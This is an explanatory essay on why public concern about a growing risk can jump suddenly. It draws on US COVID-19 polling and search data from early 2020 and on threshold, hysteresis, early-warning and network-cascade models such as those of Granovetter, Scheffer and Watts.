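# Why Public Concern About a Risk Can Jump Suddenly: Threshold and Cascade Models, COVID-19 in Early 2020, and AI

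## What does it mean for public concern about a risk to jump?

Public concern about a growing danger often stays low for a long time and then rises within days or weeks. This happened in the United States in early 2020, as COVID-19 spread. In February, only 27% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they avoided crowded public places. Between 19 and 31 March, 67% did. Part of the change took only a few days. Gallup's *Americans Rapidly Answering the Call to Isolate, Prepare* (2020) reports that the share of adults who had avoided events with large crowds, such as concerts and sports, rose from 59% in polling on 13 to 15 March to 79% on 16 to 19 March.

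Sociologists, economists and ecologists have all built models of sudden collective change, and several different processes could produce figures like these. Choosing between them requires being clear about what "concern" means, because the word covers at least four things.

### Attention, perceived risk, priority and behaviour

Attention is how much people look at, search for or talk about a risk. Perceived risk is how likely or harmful they believe it to be. Priority is how high they rank it among the problems they want dealt with, and protective behaviour is what they do to avoid harm.

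These do not always change together. Suppose a town lies below a dam. In spring the local paper reports a crack in the dam, and searches for the dam's name rise a hundredfold by evening. Engineers call the crack shallow, so the average resident's estimate of the chance of a collapse rises only from 1% to 2%. Nobody moves house, and most people still want the council to deal with the hospital closure first. In autumn a second inspection finds that the crack has deepened, and the average estimate rises to 30%. Searches rise far less than in spring because everyone already knows about the dam. Then the council shuts the riverside road, and traffic on it drops to zero overnight, even though some of the people who used it still dismiss the danger. A researcher would date the town's alarm to spring using only the search data, but to autumn using only the surveys.

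Attention has the best daily records. Google Trends, a public tool, shows the share of Google searches in a place that were for a given term, scaled so that the peak of the chosen period is 100. *Fluctuation of Public Interest in COVID-19 in the United States* (Husain, Briggs and colleagues, 2020) used it to track searches for "coronavirus". The index stayed below 12 through January and most of February, declining between 1 and 21 February, then climbed to 99 between 9 and 12 March. It does not show how many people searched, or whether they were afraid or curious. On 11 March the top American searches were about the actor Tom Hanks, who had tested positive, and the National Basketball Association, which had suspended its games. Each drew more than ten million searches, compared with about five million for coronavirus symptoms. Researchers also count news stories or airtime, but these measure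 what editors chose to run, which may lead or follow their audience's concerns.

Measures of perceived risk depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Ciancio, Kämpfen and colleagues (2020), in *Know your epidemic, know your response*, surveyed 5,414 American adults between 10 and 16 March. They asked for the percent chance of catching the virus within three months and the chance of dying after catching it. Multiplying the two gives the chance a person sees of dying of the disease in that period. Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour*, asked a younger online sample about other people as well. Respondents put their own chance of infection below that of the average person in their neighbourhood, their state or the country, so a poll about "you" and a poll about "Americans" could find different levels of concern on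 the same day. Many pollsters instead ask how worried people are, and the answers reflect temperament as well as perceived likelihood and harm. Worry can also lag behind behaviour. In the polling behind FOX 2 Detroit's *Nationwide survey shows 94% of Americans avoiding large groups*, the share who were extremely or very worried about infection rose only from 22% in February to 31% in mid-March, when most adults were already avoiding large events.

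Priority is usually measured by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country today, a question George Gallup developed in the 1930s. In Gallup's polls, 13% named COVID-19 in early March 2020 and 45% in the first half of April. Because people have to choose between problems, fewer can name a danger they fear as much as before if a worse problem appears. People also tend to name current problems. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared the question with one about the most important "issue" and got strikingly similar responses, which mostly reflected how bad a problem looked at the time.

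Future dangers therefore score low on this measure. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned members of a national sample one of four wordings of the question. With the traditional wording, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. When the question asked for the most serious future threat to the world if nobody acted to stop it, the economy fell to 10% and global warming or the environment rose to 25%. A low score on the traditional question is therefore poor evidence that people would rank a future danger low if asked about the future.

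To measure behaviour, researchers use either self-reports or instruments. Ciancio and colleagues counted people as distancing if they had done at least one of nine things in the past week, from cancelling a trip to avoiding restaurants. About 70% met this low standard. Location data from mobile phones do not depend on people's memory or their wish to look responsible. *Mobile device location data reveal human mobility response to state-level stay-at-home orders* reports that the share of people staying at home in the District of Columbia rose from 27% to 54% within two weeks in mid-March, before the stay-at-home order there. But location data do not show why people stay at home. They may do so because their office has closed or an event has been cancelled, whether or not the virus frightens them.

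### How fast growth can produce a jump without social influence

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each period of equal length. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, then stays constant. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* gives the formula as (ln 2)/*r*, where *r* is the growth rate. If cases double every three days, *r* is about 0.23 per day, and the count rises by roughly 26% each day. Starting from 100 cases, the count after *t* days is 100 × 2^(*t*/3).

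| Day | Total cases | Added in the previous six days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 6 | 400 | 300 |
| 12 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 18 | 6,400 | 4,800 |
| 24 | 25,600 | 19,200 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 76,800 |

The growth rate stays constant, yet three quarters of all the cases arrive in the last six days. American case counts in March 2020 grew about this fast. *Association of Mobile Phone Location Data Indications of Travel and Stay-at-Home Mandates* reports that before states issued stay-at-home orders, their median doubling time was 2.6 days, with a range from 1.3 to 4.3. These are confirmed cases, which also rise when laboratories test more people, so they track the spread of infection only to the extent that testing and reporting hold steady.

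Suppose each person becomes alarmed once the case count passes some personal level, regardless of how others react, and that these levels range from 10,000 to 100,000. In the table's epidemic, cases pass 10,000 on about day 20 and 100,000 on about day 30. No one is alarmed for almost three weeks, and then everyone becomes alarmed over about ten days. If the danger grew by 2% a year, the same tenfold increase would take more than a century. *Missing the Slow Train* (Olson, 2016) cites a rough estimate by David Rejeski of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, that many changes slower than 2 to 3% a year never get political or public attention.

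All this assumes that people respond to the number of cases. If each doubling adds the same amount of worry instead, concern rises in a straight line through the whole month, without a jump. Ciancio and colleagues modelled perceived risk this second way and estimated that each doubling of the national count went with a rise of 3.8 percentage points in the perceived chance of infection. At that rate, the ten doublings in the table would add 38 points, spread evenly over thirty days. One week of data is not enough to tell which version is more accurate, and the answer may well differ between belief and behaviour.

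### Three explanations and their predictions

Public concern about a risk may jump because the danger itself is growing fast. It may also jump because of a common shock, a single event or news item that many people react to independently. Or people may react to each other, taking the risk more seriously after they see friends cancel trips or colleagues stop shaking hands.

This last explanation uses three terms. A threshold is the share of other people who must react before a given person does. A cascade is a chain of reactions in which each person's response triggers more responses from others. A tipping point is the level of a slowly changing condition at which low concern stops being stable and concern jumps.

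In their pure forms the explanations lead to different expectations.

| Cause of the jump | Timing | Geography | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger grew fast | Concern rises in step with the danger | Strongest where the danger is greatest | Concern subsides as the danger does |
| A common shock | A sudden rise at the news, with no build-up | Simultaneous wherever the news arrives | Concern fades as the news ages, even if the danger remains |
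| People reacted to each other | A build-up that gathers speed as more people join | Spreads along social ties, so some groups lead and others follow | Concern outlasts the conditions that set it off |

These expectations about timing have some mathematical support. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, showed that the way people come to adopt a new product or practice affects the shape of the adoption curve. If people respond only to a constant outside source, the curve rises fastest at the start and slows from then on, however much their typical delays vary. If they catch the habit from earlier adopters, the curve can be S-shaped, with a slow start, but it cannot accelerate once half the population has adopted. If they wait until enough others have adopted, early growth can be faster than exponential. These results assume that people mix at random, that they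 never drop out, and that the outside source stays constant. A run of increasingly alarming headlines would break the last assumption and produce an accelerating curve without any social influence.

*Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function of a social system* (Crane and Sornette, 2008) compares two bursts of online searching that show the contrast between shock and build-up. Searches for "tsunami" shot up after the Asian disaster of 26 December 2004, with no build-up, and then declined slowly. Searches for "Harry Potter movie" grew well before the film's release and fell away almost symmetrically afterwards, which Crane and Sornette attributed to word of mouth. But film-goers can know a release date in advance, and studios advertise, so a build-up is weaker evidence of social influence than it looks. An exponentially growing danger will also produce a build-up.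 Timing can help to separate a common shock from the other two explanations, but it is much less help in separating those two from each other.

Geography can help there, because if local danger drives concern, people in the places with the most cases should be the most alarmed. In the survey by Ciancio and colleagues, residents of Washington, California and New York, where the virus was already spreading widely, put their chance of infection at 21% on average, and people in the other states put it at 20%. Perceived infection risk followed the national case count, with no clear link to the count in a person's own state. This is evidence against local danger as the source of the belief, although people elsewhere may simply have judged, correctly, that the epidemic would reach them. Attention did respond to local news: Bento, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence from internet search data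 shows information-seeking responses to news*, found that searches for "coronavirus" rose by about 36% on the day after a state announced its first case. Social influence is the hardest of the three to tie to a location, because the people someone copies may live nearby or appear only on a screen.

The decline after a peak also helps distinguish a common shock from a cascade. Bento and colleagues found that the extra searches disappeared in less than a week or two, while schools were closing and official measures were getting stricter, as expected of a response to a common shock. Crane and Sornette measured how daily views declined after bursts in about 500,000 YouTube videos. When an outside event set off the burst and viewers did not pass the video on, views ten days after the peak were about 4% of their level one day after it, based on the typical rate of decay. The figure was about 25%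 when an outside event started the burst and viewers did pass the video on, and about 63% when the burst grew by word of mouth. The middle case means that a common shock can start a cascade, so both explanations can be true of one jump.

Opinions may persist longer than views of a video. Scheffer, Westley and Brock (2003), in *Slow Response of Societies to New Problems*, modelled attitudes to a slowly worsening problem in a society where people face peer pressure to conform. When that pressure is strong, most people switch from passive to active at one level of perceived severity and switch back only at a considerably lower one, a gap called hysteresis. When the pressure is weak and people differ enough, attitudes rise and fall smoothly along the same path. Scheffer and colleagues add that if people were identical and all changed their minds at the same level of severity, attitudes would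 also shift suddenly without any peer pressure. They think this is unlikely, but it means that a sudden rise in concern doesn't by itself show that people influenced each other. To look for hysteresis, a researcher has to observe concern falling again, and a record that stops in March 2020 contains only the rise.

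## How can a slowly growing danger produce a sudden shift in opinion?

A group's behaviour can change a great deal even when its members barely change. The classic demonstration is Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which uses a riot as its example. In the model, each person in a crowd joins the riot once the share already rioting reaches that person's threshold. The risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, so a cautious person may join a large riot but not a small one. People with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter calls instigators, will riot even if no one else does.

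### One person can decide the outcome

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each person will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, which makes two rioters, enough for the person with a threshold of 2 to join. The riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

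If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. This change raises the average threshold by only 0.01. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

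The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have joined by step *t*. At the next step, everyone with a threshold at or below *r*(*t*) takes part, so

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

If 60% have joined, the next figure is *F*(60%), the share of people with thresholds of 60% or less. The process stops at a fixed point, where *r* = *F*(*r*) and nobody still standing by has seen enough rioters to join. In the original square, two people have thresholds of 1 or less, three have thresholds of 2 or less, and so on, so there is always one more person ready to riot than there are rioters. After the swap, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so the process stops at one rioter.

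Because real thresholds are unlikely to be so neatly spaced, Granovetter also tried a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average threshold of 25 in a crowd of 100. He kept the average fixed and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around it. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters grows gradually to about six. Just beyond that point, the number jumps to nearly 100.

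A wider spread means more people have thresholds low enough to start a riot. Below the critical spread, the riot stops growing when too few of the remaining people have thresholds low enough to join. Above it, the riot keeps growing until almost everyone has joined. A small increase in spread can be enough to change the outcome. With a standard deviation of 12, about 1.9% of people would riot alone, and the rule above gives a final turnout of about 4%. With a standard deviation of 12.5, about 2.3% would riot alone, and nearly everyone ends up joining.

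Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. In the threshold model, people's dispositions stay the same when a crowd turns violent and only their behaviour changes, though observers often suppose that the situation has transformed them. Similarly, if most of a town suddenly starts avoiding restaurants during an epidemic, many residents may have been willing to do so for weeks if enough others did.

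Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Granovetter considers crowds of 100 formed at random in a city whose residents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%. He calculates that 37% of these crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14% will contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. About half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although all come from the same population.

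The game theorist Thomas Schelling developed a closely related model in the same decade. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* traces it to his work on racial segregation in the early 1970s, in which households leave a neighbourhood when its racial make-up passes what they will accept, and each departure changes the make-up for those who remain. Granovetter adapted his thresholds from these studies. Schelling's book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978) presented the general version, the critical-mass model, and applied it to cases such as seminar attendance, applause and bank runs. Schelling emphasised that one group can settle at several levels of participation, while Granovetter asked where a group ends up when it starts with no one participating, and how a slight change in its make-up can alter that outcome.

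### Why concern can shift late and abruptly

In Granovetter's riot model, conditions outside the crowd stay fixed, but a growing danger can be represented as a fall in people's thresholds, since people need less company to act on a threat that looks more serious. If thresholds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12, and a steadily growing danger lowers their average from 30 to 25, final participation rises only from under 1% to about 4%. When the average falls one more point, to 24, nearly everyone takes part.

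Scheffer and colleagues included the growing problem in their model of passive and active attitudes, where being active means wanting action against the problem. A person's choice depends partly on the benefit they see in acting, which grows with the perceived severity of the problem. It also depends on a social penalty, which rises with the square of the distance between the person's attitude and the group's average, and on a random term that makes people differ.

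Opinion shifts late because nearly everyone is passive at the start, so anyone who becomes active faces almost the full social penalty, and only people who see an unusually large benefit do so. Most others stay passive even after the problem has become serious enough that they would act if they ignored their peers. The shift is abrupt because each person who becomes active moves the group's average, which reduces the penalty for the next person. Beyond a certain severity, each round of switching triggers another until most people are active.

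The same social pressure explains the hysteresis described earlier, because anyone who relaxes early as the problem shrinks has to disagree with an active majority. Scheffer and colleagues conclude that such societies also tend to keep focusing on old problems until they have thoroughly solved them.

Homogeneous groups under strong peer pressure wait longest and then move most abruptly, because few of their members act early. In a more varied group, a few people do act early, and their example gradually makes it easier for others to follow. With few such examples, the pressure to stay passive remains strong until the problem is severe enough to persuade many people at nearly the same time. Scheffer and colleagues also expect more hysteresis when a society lacks opinion leaders who could move first, and when a problem is complex, because people then rely more on each other's judgement. A credible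 authority that plays down the problem can delay the shift, as can other problems that compete for attention.

Scheffer and colleagues cite better evidence for peer pressure than for hysteresis. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people had to say which of three lines matched a given line in length. Working alone, they made errors less than 1% of the time. When everyone else in the room was an accomplice who chose the wrong line, they chose it too in more than a third of cases. John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people's response to a call for help depends on how they read the reactions of those around them. These experiments show that people conform in small groups over a few minutes, but they do not follow a whole society while a danger grows and then recedes. Scheffer and colleagues rely on Malcolm Gladwell's popular book *The Tipping Point* (2000) for the claim that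 public opinion shifts suddenly.

### A worked example

One equation is enough to illustrate the jump and the hysteresis. Let *x* be the share of people who are concerned, *h* the net evidence for concern, and *J* the strength of peer influence. Then

*x* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*h* + *Jx*))).

The right-hand side turns any total of evidence and influence into a share between 0 and 1. The share *x* appears on both sides because concerned people make others more likely to be concerned. A solution is a value of *x* that makes the two sides equal, like Granovetter's fixed point. The equation is a rewritten form of the one used by Scheffer and colleagues, but the numbers below are invented for illustration.

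To find out when concern jumps, solve the equation for *h*:

*h* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) − *Jx*.

The slope of *h* with respect to *x* is 1/(*x*(1 − *x*)) − *J*. If this slope is positive everywhere, each level of evidence corresponds to exactly one level of concern, and concern rises smoothly as the evidence grows. Since *x*(1 − *x*) is at most 1/4, the first term is at least 4, so the slope can turn negative only if *J* is above 4. Some levels of evidence are then compatible with both low and high concern.

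With *J* = 6, the slope is zero at *x* = 21% and *x* = 79%, where *h* = −2.58 and *h* = −3.42 respectively. The table shows how concern changes as the evidence slowly strengthens and then slowly weakens again.

| Net evidence *h* | Concern as evidence rises, *J* = 6 | Concern as evidence falls, *J* = 6 | Concern without peer influence, *J* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.6 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| −3.4 | 4% | 82% | 3% |
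| −3.0 | 7% | 93% | 5% |
| −2.6 | 18% | 96% | 7% |
| −2.5 | 96% | 96% | 8% |

As the evidence, *h*, increases, concern rises slowly to 21% and then jumps to about 96% when *h* reaches −2.58. When the evidence weakens, concern stays high until *h* falls to −3.42, and then drops from 79% to about 4%. Between those two values of *h*, whether a society's concern is high or low depends on its recent history. Without peer influence, the same increase in evidence raises concern smoothly from 3% to 8%.

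Even a jump in concern takes time. Suppose people update their views once a day, and the evidence stops rising at *h* = −2.5, just past the tipping point. Starting from 21%, concern reaches only 34% after six days, but 93% after twelve. An observer would see concern rise slowly and then quickly, although the evidence stayed constant throughout.

A temporary shock can also trigger the jump early. At *h* = −3.2, concern is at 5%, and a news event would have to push it above 60% for it to keep rising by itself. At *h* = −2.7, concern is at 12%, and a push to just above 34% would be enough. After a smaller push, concern falls back. The same event could therefore have no lasting effect in one month but start a cascade a few months later.

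The equation can mislead when used to compare societies, because it includes only the push from people who are concerned. In the model of Scheffer and colleagues, unconcerned people push back equally hard, which is equivalent to subtracting *J*/2 from the evidence. With this correction, stronger peer pressure (a higher *J*) makes the jump in concern both later and larger. When *J* = 6, the jump comes when 60% of people would be concerned if they judged alone, but only 21% are. When *J* = 8, those figures are 74% and 15%.

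*Critical Transitions in Public Opinion* (Chung, Chew and Lai, 2016) looks for hysteresis in American presidential elections from 1980 to 2008. It uses the average vote in 13 states that always voted Republican to measure how attractive the party's candidate was in each year. In California the Republican vote fell sharply by 1992. By 2000 the candidate was attractive again, and the party had recovered in Texas and some other states, but not in California. Seventeen other swing states followed California's pattern. This fits hysteresis, but the evidence is only eight elections. A lasting change in who lives in a state, or in what the parties stand for there, could produce the same pattern without any peer pressure.

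### What happens when people are less predictable

People in Granovetter's model follow their thresholds exactly, but real people sometimes act on impulse, misjudge a situation or stay at home for unrelated reasons. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that such deviations can, surprisingly, make groups easier to predict.

Macy and Evtushenko simulated 100 groups of 100 people, drawn from Granovetter's critical distribution, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. In their simulations, a person is almost certain to stay out when participation is far below their threshold and almost certain to join when it is far above. The probability of joining rises smoothly in between and is 50% at the threshold. On average, people act against their thresholds about 3% of the time, and those who have joined can drop out again.

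When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the others failed. The outcome depended on small chance differences in who was in each group. With the added randomness, participation rose to 100% across the groups within about 25 rounds. A gap in the thresholds stops a cascade permanently if people never deviate from them, but if they sometimes do, the cascade resumes once someone acts a little early. In the square with the missing second rioter, one impulsive person would be enough to restart the riot.

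The effect depends on group size. Groups of ten remained hard to predict because they had larger gaps between people's thresholds and fewer people to bridge them. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation within ten rounds. Public opinion involves millions of people, so one person's exact threshold seems less likely to decide the outcome.

Randomness can make some groups less predictable. When people follow their thresholds exactly, cascades always fail in groups with too few instigators. When Macy and Evtushenko allowed for chance behaviour, some of these cascades succeeded, and it became harder to predict which would. They suggest that such accidental beginnings may help explain political surprises like the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. A society could likewise become alarmed about a danger somewhat before the tipping point if enough people happen to react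 early. The simulations assume that everyone can see how many people in the whole group have acted, but in reality people mostly see their own contacts and what the media show them.

### Can anyone see a tipping point coming?

If concern can jump with little change in the danger, it would be useful to know when a jump is near. Researchers in ecology and climate science have proposed a general warning sign called critical slowing down. As a system approaches a tipping point, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances.

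In the worked example, suppose a minor news story briefly raises concern by one percentage point. The fraction of this extra concern that remains after one round of updating is *Jx*(1 − *x*). With *J* = 6, about 12% remains at *h* = −4, 39% at *h* = −3, 87% at *h* = −2.6, and all of it at the tipping point.

This has two measurable consequences. Concern on one day becomes more similar to concern on the day before, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. New disturbances also arrive before earlier ones fade, so the variance of concern increases. If random disturbances of the same size arrive in every round, the variance is about four times as large at *h* = −2.6 as at *h* = −4. Average concern at *h* = −2.6 is still only 18%, so in principle researchers could use the fluctuations to anticipate a jump that the average does not reveal.

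Some data on human behaviour show these patterns. Kuehn, Martens and Romero (2013), in *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity*, analysed about 477 million Twitter messages from the second half of 2009. The variance and autocorrelation in the use of hashtags for Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas rose before each holiday. But people know when these holidays are coming and talk about them more as they approach, so the larger fluctuations may reflect the greater number of messages rather than a loss of stability. The signals gave no warning of the burst of messages after Michael Jackson's sudden death, and Kuehn and colleagues found the spikes in messages about flu unpredictable. These two cases are more relevant to public concern about a risk than the holidays are.

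Chung and colleagues found the warning signal, slowing down, in President George H. W. Bush's approval ratings in 1991, a year before the election to which they dated the lasting Republican losses. This is closer to a real shift in opinion, but it is a single case, identified long afterwards. Their forecast for 2016, which did not rely on the warning signal, was less successful. They calculated that the Republicans could lose with between 175 and 228 electoral votes if President Obama's approval rating stayed at about 52%, but Donald Trump won the election.

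The signals can also appear when no tipping point is near. *Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) examines stable, hierarchical systems in which some parts affect others much more than they are affected in return. A small disturbance in such a system can grow for a while before it dies away, and the paper proves that variance and autocorrelation then rise just as they would near a tipping point. Its empirical example is brain activity during epileptic seizures, but public opinion plausibly has the same structure, since a large broadcaster influences a typical viewer far more than the viewer influences it.

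Simulations of epidemics give mixed results. In *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, Olajide, Lutscher and Smith? (2026) simulated a disease that slowly becomes more transmissible, along with social-media posts about it, and tested whether variance and autocorrelation could predict the outbreak. Variance in reported cases worked almost perfectly under some kinds of random noise, but the same signals in social-media posts did little or no better than chance. The posts in this model don't affect anyone's behaviour, so the result shows how well posts predict disease but is not a direct test for tipping points in opinion. Olajide and colleagues also cite Pananos and colleagues, who used a model in which behaviour and disease affect each other and found that the signals did detect a decline in vaccine uptake.

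Ordinary polls would make the task even harder. When 10% of people are concerned, a random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about one percentage point, which could easily hide small changes in how much concern fluctuates. The method also needs frequent measurements over a long period, and pollsters rarely ask the same question about a new danger every day. Search and social-media data are frequent enough, but they measure attention rather than concern. On present evidence, rising variance in such data is a weak basis for predicting a jump in public concern.

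### The problem of measuring thresholds

Researchers can rarely observe a person's threshold before that person acts, so they usually infer it afterwards from the order in which people acted. If someone is the 38th in a group of 100 to act, researchers record a threshold of 37%. Thresholds inferred this way will reproduce the original sequence perfectly, whatever caused it, so the fit is not evidence that people influenced each other. Granovetter himself calls the procedure tautological.

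Granovetter illustrates the problem with an example from the sociologist Max Weber. When it starts to rain, people in a street open their umbrellas at about the same time because they are getting wet, not because others have done so. An observer who noted the order in which they opened them could still assign everyone a threshold. He accepts that the model is in effect false if nearly everyone's true threshold is 0% or 100%, because hardly anyone's behaviour then depends on other people's. But the observer could not tell from the order alone whether that is the case.

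The worked example has the same weakness. A rise in concern from 21% to 96% could be explained equally well by peer influence of *J* = 6 and a tiny increase in evidence, or by no peer influence and a large increase in evidence, from *h* = −1.3 to *h* = 3.2. To tell these apart, a researcher would need a separate measure of the evidence people had. *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping* (2023), a paper on speeding up climate action, argues that critical thresholds are so hard to isolate in social systems that "tipping processes" is a better term than "tipping points".

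Researchers can test the models on data they did not use to fit them. Granovetter reports an early attempt by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how women's thresholds related to their personal characteristics. He then predicted the thresholds of women in the other five villages and, from those, how family planning would spread there.

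When personal characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted worse than standard statistical methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were nearly perfect. But Granovetter points out that some of the characteristics were measured after the period began, so adopting family planning may have influenced them.

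Another approach does not require measuring individual thresholds. In 2005 Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, used a threshold model in which a shared outside influence changes slowly, much like the growing danger in the worked example. They compared the same social change in different places, measuring the height of the peak (the maximum speed of the change) and how long the peak lasted. If people act independently, a peak half as long should be twice as high. If imitation is strong enough to bring a population close to a tipping point, a peak half as long should be only about 1.6 times as high, because the height varies with the duration to the power of −2/3. The thresholds need not be known because this prediction holds for a wide range of threshold distributions.

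Michard and Bouchaud tested the model on falling birth rates in European countries, the spread of mobile phones in five of those countries, and how applause died away after performances in a Paris concert studio. The estimated exponents lay between −0.62 and −0.71, close to the predicted −0.67 and well away from the −1 expected without imitation. In two recordings the applause stopped in less than a second, as the model predicts for very strong imitation. They could not test the model on American crime figures because the states were too similar.

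The exponents could have come out near −1, so these results count against the claim that threshold models can fit any result. But the data are noisy, and Michard and Bouchaud concede that no single data set is especially impressive. Data on birth rates, phones and applause may also be a poor guide to how people respond to danger. A more direct test would give people the same evidence about a risk, vary what they learn about other people's reactions, and see whether their own reactions change.

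## When does concern spread from a few people to a whole network?

In Granovetter's riot, everyone can see the whole crowd, but someone deciding whether to cancel a holiday because of an epidemic mostly sees what family, friends and colleagues are doing. Two people with the same threshold may therefore react weeks apart if one knows several people who have already reacted and the other doesn't. How far concern spreads then depends on who knows whom as well as on people's thresholds.

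### A row of neighbours

Ana, Ben, Carl, Dina and Eve live in a row of houses. Each knows the people next door, and all five know the local shopkeeper. Each of the six becomes concerned about a danger once at least a third of their own contacts are concerned.

Suppose Ana reads a report and becomes concerned without anyone's influence. Ben has only three contacts (Ana, Carl and the shopkeeper), so Ana's concern alone is enough to make him concerned. Ben's concern then spreads to Carl. The shopkeeper, with two concerned contacts out of five, becomes concerned too, followed by Dina and Eve.

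If Ben is also friends with Eve, Ana is only one of his four contacts, so he stays calm. The shopkeeper, with one concerned contact out of five, stays calm too, and concern stops with Ana. It also stops with her if she and Ben have never met, because the shopkeeper is then her only contact. Adding a link and removing one therefore have the same effect here. The shopkeeper has the most contacts and is the hardest person to make concerned, but is also the most effective starting point, because if the shopkeeper becomes concerned first, everyone else follows in all three versions.

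An observer who counted only how many people had already reacted would think the neighbours had quite different thresholds. In the first version, Ben reacts after one other person, Carl and the shopkeeper after two, and Dina and Eve after four. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports the same effect in simulations of large networks, where thresholds measured against the whole population varied widely even when everyone needed the same share of their own contacts to act before they did. The broad range of thresholds in Granovetter's model can therefore arise even if people differ little in temperament.

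### How many contacts allow a large cascade?

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts worked out when one person can set off a cascade across a very large network. In his model, a person with *k* contacts reacts once a fraction *f* of them have reacted. At the start, almost nobody has more than one concerned contact. One contact is 1/*k* of the total, so it can make someone react only if they have at most 1/*f* contacts. If the threshold is 18%, that means people with five contacts or fewer.

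A large cascade needs these easily tipped people to be connected to each other, in a cluster that extends through the whole network. If they are scattered, concern reaches a few of them and then runs into people whom one contact can't tip. Watts expressed the requirement as

Σ *k*(*k* − 1) *ρₖ* *pₖ* > *z*.

Here *pₖ* is the share of people with *k* contacts, *ρₖ* is the share of those people who are easily tipped, meaning that a single contact is enough, and *z* is the average number of contacts. A randomly chosen link leads to someone with *k* contacts with probability *k pₖ*/*z*, because well-connected people have more links leading to them. If that person is easily tipped, concern can continue along their other *k* − 1 links. Dividing both sides by *z* therefore shows that the condition is that each link along which concern travels must lead, on average, to more than one further link.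 *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) describes this average as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. It also notes that most of a network can be connected without containing a connected cluster of easily tipped people.

If links form at random and everyone has the same threshold, the condition depends only on that threshold and the average number of contacts. Solving it gives these ranges:

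| Threshold | Most contacts an easily tipped person can have | Average contacts at which one person can start a large cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.0 to 13.7 |
| 18% | 5 | 1.0 to 5.8 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| 30% | 3 | None |

Below the lower limit, the network consists of small separate groups. Above the upper limit, most people have so many calm contacts that one concerned contact makes no difference. Simulations of 10,000 people gave similar but not identical limits. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) explains that in a finite network a cascade can sometimes spread from one cluster of easily tipped people to another, so some large cascades occur outside the predicted range.

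Near the lower limit, cascades come in all sizes, and small ones are much more common than large ones. Near the upper limit, almost every cascade stops immediately, but a rare one reaches practically everybody, because once the easily tipped people have reacted, the others have several concerned contacts instead of one. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 people with an average of 6.14 contacts, and only one trial produced a large cascade. Nothing about the person who started that cascade would have distinguished the trial in advance. If public concern works like this, a long record of ignored warnings is weak evidence that people will ignore the next one.

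When thresholds vary more from person to person, large cascades become possible over a wider range of connectivity, because some people with many contacts have low thresholds and can spread concern widely. But more variation in the number of contacts narrows that range, because people with few contacts become concerned more easily but can influence few others.

More contacts always help a virus spread, but they can hinder the spread of concern. For networks in which people have similar numbers of contacts, *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, a 2014 review, puts the dividing line for both at one divided by the average number of contacts. A disease spreads widely if its transmission rate is above that value, while a large threshold cascade is possible only if the threshold is below it.

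### Why a change of behaviour may not travel like news

Granovetter argued in 1973 that information travels furthest through acquaintances. Close friends tend to know each other and hear the same things, whereas an acquaintance may belong to a different circle and bring news from it. Later work on "small worlds" showed that a few such long-range ties are enough for a disease or a piece of news to cross a large network quickly.

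Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that this does not apply to everything that spreads. People can catch a cold or learn a football score from one source, so these are simple contagions. A complex contagion requires contact with at least two people who have already adopted it. If each meeting with an infected friend carries a 10% risk of infection, ten meetings carry a 65% risk. But if postponing a wedding is a complex contagion, a couple who hear the suggestion ten times from one friend still need to hear it from someone else.

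Centola and Macy give four reasons why people may need several sources. Some actions become easier or more useful as more people join in. A surprising claim is more credible if several people make it. Unusual behaviour seems more legitimate if several friends have adopted it. Emotions can build up when people gather. At least credibility and legitimacy seem relevant to an unfamiliar danger, because people may assume that a single worried friend is just anxious by nature.

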